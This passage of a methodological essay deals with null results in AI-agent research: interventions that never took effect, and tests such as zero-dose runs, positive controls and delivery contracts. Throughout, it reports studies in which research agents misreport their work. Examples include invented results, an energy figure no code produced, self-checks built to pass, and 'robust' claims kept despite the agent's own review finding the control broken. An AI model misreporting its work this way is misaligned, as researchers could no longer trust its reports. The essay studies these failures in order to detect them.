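Memory is a less visible source of contamination. Coding harnesses load instruction files from both the project and the user's own configuration, and some also reload notes the agent wrote in earlier sessions. If a treated run goes first and its notes survive, the baseline run starts with what the treated agent learned. Dong and colleagues' rules for a run without memory are a useful model. Each run gets a new workspace, with no resumed session and no shared history, cache or memory folder. If the harness can't switch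 memory off, the run starts with an empty memory.

### The effect of assignment and the effect of use

When some runs ignore a document provided as the treatment, comparing them with the runs that used it can show a large effect even if the document is useless.

Suppose an agent faces 50 easy tasks, of which it passes 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which it passes 20%. It has a skill that doesn't affect its pass rate on either kind. It opens the skill on 40 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, perhaps because the easy tasks look more like the skill's description. Among the runs that opened it, the agent passes 36 + 2 = 38 of 50, or 76%. Among the others, it passes 9 + 8 = 17 of 50, or 34%. The skill appears to add 42 percentage points. If the agent instead opened it mainly when stuck, the skill would appear to lower the pass rate substantially. Comparing all runs in each arm correctly shows no effect,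 with a 55% pass rate whether or not the skill is available.

In *Learning by Doing*, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 read none of the skills in 4% to 7% of runs on one benchmark at its lower effort settings, and those runs passed only 16% to 18% of the time. They may have failed because the agent didn't read a skill, or because the tasks were harder or the runs went wrong early. The paper therefore doesn't claim that reading a skill is necessary for a gain.

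Medical researchers have precise terms for this distinction. In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) contrast the effect of assignment, or intention-to-treat effect, with the per-protocol effect, which is the difference in outcomes if everyone had followed the assigned treatment. A randomised trial with complete data can estimate the effect of assignment with almost no assumptions. People often mistake the per-protocol effect for the effect among patients who did follow their assigned treatment, and analyse only those patients. Hernán and colleagues warn that that analysis may be biased unless it adjusts for whatever influences both adherence and outcome.

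They also reject the common complaint that non-use biases the effect of assignment towards zero. A company deciding whether to install an optional skill needs to know the effect of installing it, including when agents ignore it. Vercel's result of zero is a fair but imprecise estimate of that effect, though a poor measure of the documentation's quality.

Dividing the effect of assignment by the share of runs that used the treatment estimates the effect in those runs only, as with partial delivery. The estimate is valid only if the baseline never gets the treatment and an unused skill changes nothing. For Vercel's optional skill, the estimate is 0/0.44 = 0, with a standard error of about 26 to 37 points, so the data are compatible with a large benefit.

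Adding an experimental arm is usually more informative than applying a correction. Dong and colleagues compare runs without skills, runs in which a person has selected the relevant skills, and runs in which the agent must find them in a library. The difference between the last two shows how much benefit is lost when the agent has to find the skills itself. An agent can still ignore a skill that a person has selected, so an experimenter who wants to test the content alone can put the skill's full text in the prompt.

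Every run should stay in the arm it was assigned to. Lee and colleagues keep a run even when the agent invokes the wrong skill, because a change that makes agents miss the right skill may also make them choose a wrong one. Dropping those runs would remove some of the failures they want to count.

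## Why these results are accepted

When an experiment shows no improvement, people usually conclude that the idea doesn't work, and they are usually right. In the last section's experiment on shared trial history, agents with access to that history found 16 improvements in 200 trials. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a session of over 20 hours in which an agent tried to improve a training algorithm for language models. The agent documented more than 40 experiments, though some were parameter sweeps or repeat runs, and found two independent improvements.

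*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) reports that a log that recorded only successful trials omitted 43 of 50 trials. Some of the 43 may have failed for technical reasons. The paper adds that if every trial in a campaign fails, such a log is empty, as it would be if nobody had run the campaign.

People who design automated research loops expect some changes to fail. In the protocol of *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the agent makes one change at a time and runs a fixed scoring program. It keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise resets the code. It stops after about 15 experiments without an improvement. If the scored program never executes a change, the loop discards it as it would a bad idea, and 15 such changes in a row would look like a plateau and end the search. The protocol saves every experiment, so someone could check later, but people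 have little reason to recheck a discarded idea.

A no-op condition also gives the agent no error to fix. Agents work hard on errors they can see. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Bruss, Goldblum and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents working on tabular data waste compute by solving the same bugs repeatedly. When the code runs to the end and prints a plausible score, the agent presumably never starts debugging.

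### How suspicious a null result should be

Suppose that 10% of implementations do nothing, 30% of ideas work, and the test has 80% power at the 5% level. In other words, it detects 80% of real effects and reports an effect in 5% of comparisons where there is none. These inputs are assumptions, not measurements. The calculation also assumes that good ideas are as likely as bad ones to end up in faulty code. Out of 1,000 experiments:

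1. In 100, the treated arm is a no-op condition. The test finds nothing in 95% of them, which gives 95 null results.
2. In 270 (30% of the other 900), the intervention takes effect and the idea works. The test misses 20% of these, which gives 54 null results.
3. In 630, the intervention takes effect and the idea doesn't work. The test finds nothing in 95% of these, which gives 598.5 null results.

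Of the 747.5 total null results, 95 (12.7%) come from no-op conditions. A null result therefore raises the chance of a no-op only from 10% to about 13%, which is little reason to check the code. If an effect had been 90% likely beforehand, the same calculation would give about 28%.

| Null results out of 1,000 experiments | 30% of ideas work | 90% of ideas work |
|---|---|---|
| No-op condition | 95 | 95 |
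| Idea works, but the test missed it | 54 | 162 |
| Idea doesn't work | 598.5 | 85.5 |
| Total | 747.5 | 342.5 |
| Share from no-op conditions | 12.7% | 27.7% |

A reader who trusts a single null result in the first column will usually be right, but will sometimes reject a good idea. Of the 300 ideas that work, 82.5 produce a null result, and in 28.5 of those cases the experiment never tested the idea. No-op conditions account for an eighth of all null results but over a third of the good ideas that researchers wrongly drop.

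A positive result, by contrast, lowers the chance of a no-op to 2%, because only five of the 252.5 positive results come from the 100 no-op conditions. Anyone who checks only positive results is therefore checking the results least likely to have this fault.

Repeating the experiment with the same code doesn't expose a no-op, an intervention that never takes effect, because every repeat contains the same fault. A no-op gives three null results in a row 86% of the time, while an intervention that works does so only 0.8% of the time, so the repeats make bad luck an unlikely explanation. If an effect was considered 90% likely beforehand, three null results raise the chance of a no-op to about 51%.

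### Explanations that fit any null result

According to *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026), a flat learning curve can come from a weak hypothesis, a badly aligned evaluation or a defect in the code. Only a weak hypothesis gives an agent something to write about its research question. A language model can plausibly explain why almost any idea might fail, and the explanation will fit the numbers equally well if the intervention never ran. Nobody seems to have measured how much such explanations contribute to the acceptance of these results, but AutoResearchEval, a collection of agent research runs, contains clear examples.

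One agent rebuilt tauFisher, a method for reading the body's internal clock from gene activity, and tested it on artificial data. Its version output about 11.5 hours for every input and was right 16.7% of the time, no better than guessing. The outputs were also identical at low and high noise. Fei and colleagues read this as a sign that the program was broken, but the agent concluded that tauFisher relies on special features of real biological data.

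Another agent simulated battery wear and calculated that the loss of active material in an electrode becomes detectable only once 122% of the material has gone. A tenfold unit error had made the signal too weak, but the agent attributed the weak signal to the electrical properties of graphite and presented it as a critical finding against the paper it was following. The AI Scientist-v2's paper on compositional regularization similarly reported that a penalty was ineffective, although the penalty had never reached the LSTM's hidden states.

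Agents blame the method even when an error message points to the code. Zimmer and colleagues wrote ten rules for research agents, each in response to a failure they had seen. The fifth tells the agent to make an experiment work before moving on. They report that after an implementation failure, agents often say the approach "doesn't work" and try something else. In their example, an agent ran out of memory and concluded that the method doesn't scale. It later found that the program was building a large matrix unnecessarily. Once this was fixed, the method clearly beat the baseline.

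A crash at least shows that something went wrong. The fifth rule treats a crash as a bug, not as evidence that the idea is bad, so an agent that follows the rule literally would still accept a null result from a program that finished normally.

### Which results get a second look

Researchers plausibly debug surprising or welcome results more than disappointing ones, but there is little evidence that research agents do the same. In one example, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and $3,000 of model use, then asked that paper's authors to grade the results. They rejected both of the agents' main papers.

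For one paper, Claude Opus 4.8 had to find a way to detect shifts in the data given to a tabular model. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on small or artificial tests, and decided to argue that no such detector could exist. When a replication on a second model later seemed to reverse this finding, the agent spot-checked the statistics and found an error. The published timeline includes no similar check on the six rejections, although a short timeline would not list everything.

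By then the agent expected a null result, so it was surprised by the positive one. A surprising result also exposed the fault in *Goal-Autopilot*, where both baselines had a fabrication rate of 100% because no model had run. A null result on a new idea rarely surprises anyone, so a fault behind it is less likely to be noticed this way.

In the other main run, which studied the personas that language models adopt, the agent repeated a negative finding on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and on a second model family. Nothing suggests that its code was faulty. But readers find such repeats convincing, and if the runs share the code that applies the intervention, they provide no evidence that the code works.

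Automated loops add to the imbalance because they rerun the changes they keep but never the ones they discard. A kept change becomes part of every later experiment, so any fault in it has many chances to surface.

Agents often fail to scrutinize good results too. Fei and colleagues found exaggerated claims or hidden negative results in 78.1% of their analyses. But agents probably give even less attention to a null result they discard.

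### How often agents overlook what their own files show

AutoResearchEval, published in August 2026, is the broadest study of such oversights. Fei and colleagues turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 tasks. Each task included the state of knowledge and an open problem, but not the paper's answer. Eight model-harness combinations attempted every task once, from the first idea to a finished report, for a total of 800 runs. The combinations included Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, and smaller models in Codex and Gemini CLI.

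Experts read complete runs and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. An AI judge then checked all 800 runs for these patterns. It had each run's code, logs, data and report, and it could rerun calculations. On 50 runs that three experts had labelled, the judge found 81% of the experts' patterns, and 85% of the patterns it reported matched theirs. A model given only the transcript found 64% of the experts' patterns.

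Three of the patterns bear directly on why no-op conditions survive:

| Pattern | Share of the 800 analyses |
|---|---|
| The code departs from the stated method | 72.1% |
| The report presents a side effect of the program, such as a bug or noise, as a finding | 52.4% |
| The agent identifies a serious flaw in its own review and leaves it uncorrected | 82.5% |

All three categories include more than no-op conditions. In one run, the agent claimed to have used published second-order corrections in a gravitational-wave calculation, but its code used a formula the agent had written itself. The formula changed the result, so the experiment tested something other than what the report described. Conversely, Fei and colleagues classified the search that never ran, described in the section on settings, as fitting the output to the grader. The categories therefore don't show how many no-op conditions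 there were.

The percentages may be too high. The judge was instructed to list 25 to 40 distinct problems per run, which encourages it to report problems even in a decent run. The experts also refined the 45 definitions on the same 50 runs they used to test the judge. Fei and colleagues don't report how well the judge did on each pattern, and they call their frequencies indicative.

Visible engineering faults, such as crashes, numerical errors and missing files, made up only 7.9% of all failures. In most of the others, the program had run and the agent's own folder contained the evidence against the report.

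### Failed checks that change nothing

The 82.5% figure means that many agents notice a problem and carry on. In one run, an agent compared a simple model with an LSTM at forecasting the load on heating and cooling systems. The LSTM explained less than 8% of the variation, though the agent noted that over 60% is typical. In its review section, the agent wrote that the LSTM baseline was almost certainly broken and the headline finding "therefore uninterpretable". The abstract still opened by reporting that the simple model had 22.4% lower error. Retraining the LSTM or adding a naive forecast for comparison would have taken very little work.

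In a second case, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 calculated how strongly a molecular model favours one of two mirror-image forms. It reported a difference of 2.0 kilocalories per mole, against exactly 0.0 in a control. In its review, the agent noted that all 231 simulated arrangements in the control were byte-for-byte identical for the two forms, so the control could only have given zero. It also noted that single energies varied by about 9 kilocalories and that one random seed had given the opposite sign. The agent still kept the contrast in its conclusion and called the 2.0 difference "robust". The automatic grader gave the run full marks.

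The case closest to a no-op condition comes from an agent that removed half the weights of a small neural network to save energy. Its data file records the same energy before and after, 1,191.4 picojoules, but its report lists about 596 for the smaller network. No code produced that figure. The agent halved the original value because it assumed the hardware would skip the missing weights. The identical values should have prompted the agent to check the energy calculation, but it reported the number it expected instead.

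According to Fei and colleagues, such cases occur because a self-review is just more text from the same model, and nothing requires the agent to change the report in response. The next section covers checks that do require the agent to change it.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) saw the same habit when they asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that scientists had proposed. In 34 of the 64 runs they audited, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement, then documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. In 58 runs, the agent checked its own work too leniently.

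A test can repeat the error it should catch, as one of those lenient checks did. Claude Fable 5 planned to compare four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The model then wrote a program to confirm that every experiment had finished, and took the list of experiments from the launch script. The program therefore reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

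### The missing base rate

The probability calculation depends heavily on the share of implementations that do nothing, and there appears to be no published figure for that share. For an idea with a 30% chance of working, a null result comes from such an implementation 2.6% of the time if the share is 2% instead of 10%, and 36% of the time if it is 30%.

The failure categories in existing studies don't show how often the intervention never took effect. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover known scientific findings and classifies the reasons they fail. Its closest category for this problem is "unsound implementation", which also covers missing normalization and wrongly extracted answers. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four agents try to reproduce the results of 100 machine-learning papers and sorted the 400 runs into nine outcomes, none of which is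 specific to interventions that never took effect.

The nearest published count comes from *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), which examined 1,338 runs by agents that post-train AI models. In 900 runs, the agent launched at least one update of a model's weights. The paper recorded no training in the other 438, or 33%. That 33% is not a no-op rate, because a run without training may have crashed or never claimed to train anything. The 900 could also include updates that left the intended weights unchanged.

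One reason these results are accepted may be that few people look at how research agents get from a hypothesis to an experiment that can test it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that researchers have been slow to examine this step. Systems that do check a hypothesis tend to check whether it is specific and measurable, but not whether the planned comparison would show if it is true.

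### Whether stronger models will fix this

Fei and colleagues doubt that stronger models will stop making unsupported claims. Current agents can catch these claims by comparing their reports with their own files, but the researchers argue that nothing requires them to do so. The study's data partly support this view. Unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems, and total failures per 100 runs ranged only from 1,396 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 1,818 for Qwen3.7-max.

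Invented results became rarer with stronger models. The judge found them in three of 100 runs by Opus 4.8 and in 36 by Qwen3.7-max. Newer agents also do the engineering for whole projects. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents repaired rented GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the harness. Most colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five. Agents that are better at engineering should produce fewer experiments in which the intervention never takes effect.

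The best evidence for improvement comes from *Into the Unknown*, which includes newer models than AutoResearchEval. Each model submitted 15 papers:

| Model | Paper and code disagree | False claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 1 |

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its own score deserves some caution, but that can't explain the drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Lee and colleagues had told every agent in advance that the numbers in its paper must match its logs. Even so, 12 of Opus 4.8's 15 papers contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. The count fell to five for Opus 5.5, three for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-6 Astra. Fei and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about how well better models can follow such a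 requirement.

Code can match the paper and still fail to deliver the intervention. If a paper describes a steering hook, and the code contains that hook but doesn't return its result, a reader comparing the two may find nothing wrong. The results of Salunkhe and colleagues suggest that some faults of this kind persist. The most common process failure in their 400 runs, with 63 cases, was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The two stronger agents did this less often than the two weaker ones, but they measured the wrong released file or model no less often. That mistake occurred in 38 runs. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the best current models may do better.

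Fei and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of failure. In the first, the agent writes that its result is uninterpretable, and a program can block the report until the agent deals with the problem. In the second, the agent never produces a second explanation, so a program has no written doubt to detect, and they expect progress on this kind to depend on the model. Accepting a null result without considering whether the intervention ran is a failure of the second kind. A stronger model may check for this more often, but a program can also compare the two arms' outputs, whether or not the model flags a problem.

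Better models will also run more experiments. If the share of conditions in which the intervention never takes effect fell from 10% to 2% while agents ran five times as many experiments, the number of untested ideas in the record would stay the same.

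## Testing whether an intervention took effect

The six small tests below can distinguish an intervention that doesn't help from one that never took effect. Most need only a few dozen examples, so an experimenter can run them before the full experiment. They appear roughly in order of increasing effort, and a steering experiment with invented numbers illustrates all of them.

A research agent tries to make a chatbot flatter its users less. It adds a unit vector to the residual stream at layer 12, with a strength of 8. The chatbot answers 200 questions in each arm, at temperature zero and in batches of eight, and a script counts the flattering answers. The agent reports 62% flattering answers for the baseline and 60% for the treated arm, and concludes that the vector doesn't work, but its code has three faults.

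### Three tests on a fixed batch

The quickest test is to give both arms the same few questions and count the answers that differ. Suppose the experimenter sets aside 32 questions from outside the test set and generates the first 50 tokens of each answer. Rounding alone can change some answers, so the experimenter should run the baseline twice. If the two baseline runs agree on all 32 questions and the treated arm differs from them on 31, the treated arm passes, but the cause of the difference is still unknown.

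A zero-dose run, which uses the treated arm's code with the strength set to zero, can rule out some causes. It should reproduce the baseline's answers. Here 31 of the 32 answers still differ, so something other than the vector must be changing them. The treated arm's script builds its own prompts and leaves out the system prompt that the baseline uses. Once the experimenter restores the system prompt, all 32 answers match the baseline's.

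*From Behavior to Mechanism* steered Llama-3.3-70B towards asking a clarifying question instead of answering, and included a real zero-dose run. With the steering strength at zero, the model asked a clarifying question on 40% of 50 test prompts. A hosted copy of the model had asked one on 42% of the full set of 100, and 48 of the 50 local answers got the same label as the hosted ones. The run therefore also showed that the local and hosted models behaved alike on this task.

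Most interventions have a setting at which they should change nothing, such as a weight of zero for an extra loss term or a new, untrained LoRA adapter. Results at that setting should match results without the intervention. Training runs also need the same seed and order of examples, or they will differ anyway. An intervention that never runs will pass this test, so the experimenter also needs a test in which the results should change.

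With the prompts repaired, the treated arm at strength 8 differs from the baseline on only three of the 32 questions. The vector may be weak, or it may not be reaching most of the prompts. The experimenter tests this by raising the strength to 800. If the stream at this layer has a length of about 12, its original content is 1.5% as long as the added vector, so every answer the vector reaches should turn into gibberish. Only four answers do, and each is the first in its batch of eight. The hook edits `output[0]`, which in this version of the library is the first prompt's slice instead of the whole batch. After the correction, all 32 answers are gibberish at strength 800, and 27 differ from the baseline at strength 8.

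The extreme strength has to be many times the length of the stream. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used a maximum strength of 12, about the stream's length at that layer, and the text was still fluent.

This test also detects a vector of zeros, an edit that cancels exactly, and steering that starts after the model has chosen a one-letter answer. It can't show that the vector, its sign or the layer is correct, because almost any vector of that size would ruin the text.

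An absurd dose takes a different form for other interventions. An experimenter can replace an instruction with "Reply only with the word banana", or put a made-up password in a document and ask the agent for it, which also tests whether the agent read the document. For an extra loss term, the absurd dose is a huge weight. The AI Scientist-v2's penalty gives the LSTM no gradient, but it would probably have passed this test, because a huge penalty on the embeddings would still damage accuracy.

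### Weights, a positive control and a second baseline

Comparing weights before and after an intervention is mainly useful for checking training, which should change the intended weights. Steering should not change any weights, so a difference between the two arms of a steering experiment would mean that they had loaded different models. In the example, the two arms have identical weights.

For a trained model, the experimenter should compare the original weights with those in memory when the evaluation script generates its answers, so that the check also covers saving and loading. The comparison should follow more than one training step, because some weights don't change at first. Gwardys found that an older tool, which requires every trainable weight to change after one step, flagged 18% of healthy models.

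A positive control runs an intervention with a known effect through the same code. Suppose the experimenter has a vector that reliably raises the share of this chatbot's answers that are flattering to about 90%. With that vector in the treated arm, the score is again exactly 60%, because the scoring script has been opening last week's answers. The earlier tests couldn't find this fault because they compared answers, not scores. Once the script is fixed, the positive control scores 91% and the original vector 51%.

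A good positive control shares as much code as possible with the real treatment. Asking for flattery in the prompt would have tested the scoring script but not the hook. The control's effect should also be about as large as the one the experimenter hopes to find, because an experiment that detects a 29-point increase may still miss a 3-point one.

The last test is to run the full baseline twice. In the example, the second run scores 61% instead of 62%, and six of the 200 verdicts change. By the formula for paired tests, the standard error from this noise is √(0.03/200), or 1.2 points. The treated arm is 11 points below the baseline, so the noise between runs can't explain the gap. The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. If the treated and baseline verdicts differ on 40 questions, the standard error is √(0.2/200), or 3.2 points. The 11-point gap is still a clear effect, so the reported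 null result came entirely from the code.

| Test | A pass shows | A pass doesn't show | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms on a fixed batch | The arms differ by more than noise | That the intervention caused the difference | A second difference between the arms, partial delivery, scoring the wrong file |
| Zero-dose run | The treated arm's code gives the baseline's answers at zero strength | That any other strength has an effect | An intervention that never runs, partial delivery |
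| Extreme strength | The intervention can change the answers, and which ones | That the normal strength is high enough | Wrong vector, sign or layer |
| Weights before and after | The intended weights changed, or none did if none should | That the treatment, and not the ordinary loss, changed them | A loss term with no gradient; lost weights, if the comparison comes before saving |
| Positive control | The shared code and the scoring can show an effect of that size | That the real treatment took effect | Faults outside the shared code, such as a bad vector file |
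| Two baselines | How much scores vary without an intervention | Whether the intervention took effect | Every delivery fault |

When a test fails, counts of hook firings and hashes of the delivered prompts help to locate the fault.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* also reports a null result with good evidence that the intervention took effect. As a control, it removed a random direction from the residual stream at every layer. In one half of the data, this changed the text of 42 of 50 answers, but the number of clarifying questions only fell from 21 to 19. In the other half, it changed the text of 44 of 50 answers, and the number of questions stayed at 23. Removing the direction under study reduced the counts to 9 and 5. The changed texts show that the random edit took effect, so the near-zero change in the number of questions is informative.

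### What automatic tools catch

Several tools look for silent errors without being told what the experiment is about. TrainCheck, which Jiang, Zhou and colleagues present in *Training with Confidence* (2025), infers rules that normal training obeys. It works in three steps:

1. It records function calls and changes to the model and optimizer in training programs that work.
2. It looks for regularities, such as "each optimizer step changes the model's weights", and for the conditions under which each one holds. It drops a rule if it can't find such conditions.
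3. It checks a new training run against the rules while the run is in progress.

TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step of the fault. Monitors of the loss, accuracy and gradient size together caught two. The tool also found six previously unknown bugs. In one, the optimizer held the wrong weights because a user had created it before preparing the model for several GPUs.

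When the rules came from five or six similar programs, fewer than 2% of them raised false alarms. On other kinds of program, the rate was similar or lower for three of the four kinds tested and 2.6% for the fourth. A single faulty run can still set off many false alarms. In the optimizer case, rules from one unrelated program raised 100 alarms, of which 48 were false, many of them because the model lacked a component it was never meant to have. Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%, though one toy program took 1.6 times as long.

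TrainCheck missed two errors, either of which could spoil an experiment. One was a miscount of steps that stopped training too early, and the other corrupted a saved checkpoint. The tool also interferes with `torch.compile`, so it can't check compiled code. It is still in use, and Jiang and Huang presented it in a March 2026 talk, *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*.

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares training across many GPUs with a trusted version on one GPU. It first runs a baseline-against-baseline test, comparing two runs of the trusted version. The second run gets inputs with tiny random changes, about the size of a rounding error. The difference between the two runs gives a threshold for each intermediate result in the model. TTrace then runs one step of the distributed program and flags any result that differs from the trusted one by more than its threshold.

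TTrace detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, and a companion library. One of the known bugs stopped the weights from updating. With another, the loss curve took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to drift 3% from the correct one, while TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds.

torchtest2, the tool by Gwardys, needs neither a reference nor a training run. It performs up to 18 checks on a single batch, typically in about a second. Gwardys inserted 17 types of fault into 191 models that had played no part in the tool's development, and it caught 78% of them. A monitor that watched 100 training steps caught 48%.

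The tool did much worse at covering real faults. Of the 18 silent errors that TrainCheck's developers released, only three were within its scope. Gwardys could recreate two of those, including the frozen-head bug, and the tool flagged both. The other 15 were mostly in distributed training, data loading, compilers and the training loop, which a test of the model alone can't examine. Among 28 PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow, nine were silent and three were within its scope. The 78% detection rate therefore applies only to faults inside the model, and most of the real silent errors in these two collections were elsewhere.

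Automatic tools that detect broken training cannot detect an intervention that never takes effect. If a flag doesn't reach the code, the treated arm is a normal baseline run. Its weights update, its gradients flow, and it matches a trusted baseline exactly, so these tools report no error. Finding the missing treatment requires a test based on what the experiment was supposed to change.

### Requiring evidence from research agents

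According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, research agents check that an experiment ran and that a number moved, but rarely that only the tested variable differed between the arms. An experimenter can require more by making the agent write its delivery test before the run. For the flattery experiment, the file might look like this:

```yaml
intervention: add 8 x less_flattery.pt to the output of layer 12
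delivered_if:
  zero_dose_answers_equal_baseline: 32 of 32
  layer_13_input_changed_by_vector: 32 of 32
  answers_unreadable_at_strength_800: at least 30 of 32
evidence: runs/<arm>/delivery/
if_failed_or_missing: report "not tested" and leave the score blank
```

During the run, each arm saves its prompts, answers and internal measurements in the evidence folder. A separate program, which the agent can't edit, recomputes the three counts from those files and rejects the report if a count is too low or a file is missing. If the program didn't reject the report, an agent could note the failure in its limitations section and still publish its main claim, as several agents in the previous section did.

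Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, built a system to check agents that reproduce machine-learning papers. Before the agent starts, a contract lists the paper's claims, datasets, baselines, required components and expected results. Afterwards, the system checks the numbers, uses a language model to review the report against the claims, and inspects the code.

Of 30 runs, 13 passed without any of the shortcuts Yu and colleagues looked for. The agent left the experiment incomplete in 16 runs, quietly weakened the procedure in six, and left out or replaced a core part of the method in five. One of those five was meant to test a model that retrieves documents before it answers. When retrieval failed, the model answered from memory and was right 1.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% when retrieval worked. So the contract exposed many failures but didn't prevent them.

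The code check is too weak to show that the intervention took effect. The main text describes it as comparing the structure of the agent's program with a reference, but the procedure in the appendix only searches the main file for the required components. A program whose steering hook never runs would therefore pass. The appendix's decision procedure computes the result of the numerical check but never uses it.

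Yu and colleagues also tested how much each check contributes. The average score was 44.2 with all three, and it fell by 0.7 points without the numerical check, 1.6 without the code check and 5.5 without the language-model review. They conclude that the review matters most. But the drops don't isolate the effect of each check because, according to the appendix, the arms also differed in the agent's instructions. In the arm "without the code check", for example, the agent was told not to search for existing code.

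*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) is a better model for reporting a null result. The study tested whether two language models turn a verbal theory into more similar programs when the theory is written as labelled instructions instead of connected prose. Panossian fixed the criteria in advance. A run that failed a check on its execution was "invalid" and supported no conclusion, so only a valid run could count as "not supported". For each of the 320 requests, he also retrieved the provider's own record of the input, as evidence of delivery that didn't depend on his own code.

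The hypothesis failed by a wide margin. On one of the two main measures, matching a theory's two programs worked no better than chance, scoring 0.47 to 0.52 when 0.80 was required. The provider's records confirm what the models received, so a lost prompt is unlikely to explain the failure.

In one of the two stages, three parts of the analysis timed out and had to be rerun. The plan allowed only one attempt, so strictly the stage was invalid. Panossian treated it as valid because the timeouts had not affected the data. This is reasonable, but the plan was meant to prevent this kind of after-the-fact judgement. A plan should specify in advance which failures a rerun can fix, and count a stage as invalid only when a failure affects delivery or measurement.

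*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) applied similar rules to AI agents that helped to design, run and analyse its experiments. The team froze each plan before the run, tested every analysis script on positive and negative controls before using it on the results, and had a program check every reported number against the logs. These checks and the team's own reviews caught two errors, a statistic that included the wrong cases and a draft that an agent had shortened without saying so. The paper can't show how many errors they missed.

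### Cost, empty checks and chosen strengths

These checks take extra compute. In the flattery example, the fixed-batch tests take five runs of 32 answers with 50 tokens each, or 8,000 tokens. If full answers average 300 tokens, the experiment itself uses 120,000, so the tests add about 7%. The positive control and the second baseline need 200 full answers each, which together doubles the size of this small experiment. An agent that tests ten vectors needs to run these two only once, so they add 18% to the larger experiment.

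Under the previous section's assumptions, 1,000 experiments detect 216 working ideas without the tests. If the tests expose 90 of the 100 no-op conditions and the agent repairs them, the experiments detect about 22 more. A full-length positive control may be too expensive for large training runs, but a short run can still test the code.

A second objection is that an agent can write checks that always pass, either by accident, like the personal assistant's 67 empty checks, or to get its report accepted. To catch such checks, the agent again breaks something on purpose. Before the experiment, it removes the hook's `return` line, or sets the strength to zero while leaving the label at 8, and runs the check. If the check still passes, it can't show whether the intervention took effect.

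Checks can also raise false alarms, so they need to be tested on working code too. An early version of torchtest2 passed its own tests but failed 63 of 306 runs on healthy models. Most of these failures were caused by errors in the tool, and after repairs 12 of 308 runs failed.

To guard against an agent that fabricates its evidence files, the program that accepts the report can pick a few questions at random, run both arms itself and compare the answers with the saved ones. Breaking the code on purpose doesn't protect against fabrication.

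The third objection is that these tests encourage the experimenter to try many strengths and report the best. An agent that has seen flattery scores at strengths of 4, 8 and 16 can pick whichever supports its claim. The experimenter can avoid this by running the delivery tests on separate questions and checking only whether the answers changed or became unreadable, not how flattering they are. The experimenter can then choose the strength by a rule set in advance, such as using the highest strength at which the text remains fluent.

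Another solution is to report the results at every strength tested. *From Behavior to Mechanism* computed its vector on half of its prompts, tested seven strengths on the other half and reported all seven results. The share of clarifying questions rose steadily from 0% at −12 to 86% at +12. A trend like this is hard to produce by picking a lucky setting. When the result is null, the full list also shows which strengths the conclusion covers.

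### Questions to ask about a null result

If nobody can answer the first of these questions, the reader should treat the intervention as untested.

1. What measurement shows that the intervention reached the computation behind the score? A settings file isn't enough.
2. What share of the examples or runs did it reach? If the answer is a quarter, the true effect could be about four times the measured one.
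3. How many individual answers differ between the arms, and how many differ between two runs of the baseline?
4. Did the treated arm's code reproduce the baseline at zero strength, and did an extreme strength break the output?
5. If the intervention was training, did the evaluation load the changed weights? If it was a document or tool, how often did the agent use it?
6. What known effect has the same code and scoring script detected, and how large was it?
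7. How many settings did the experimenter try, and when did they choose the one in the report?
8. How large a benefit is still compatible with the data? An interval from −3 to +5 points doesn't rule out a useful gain.
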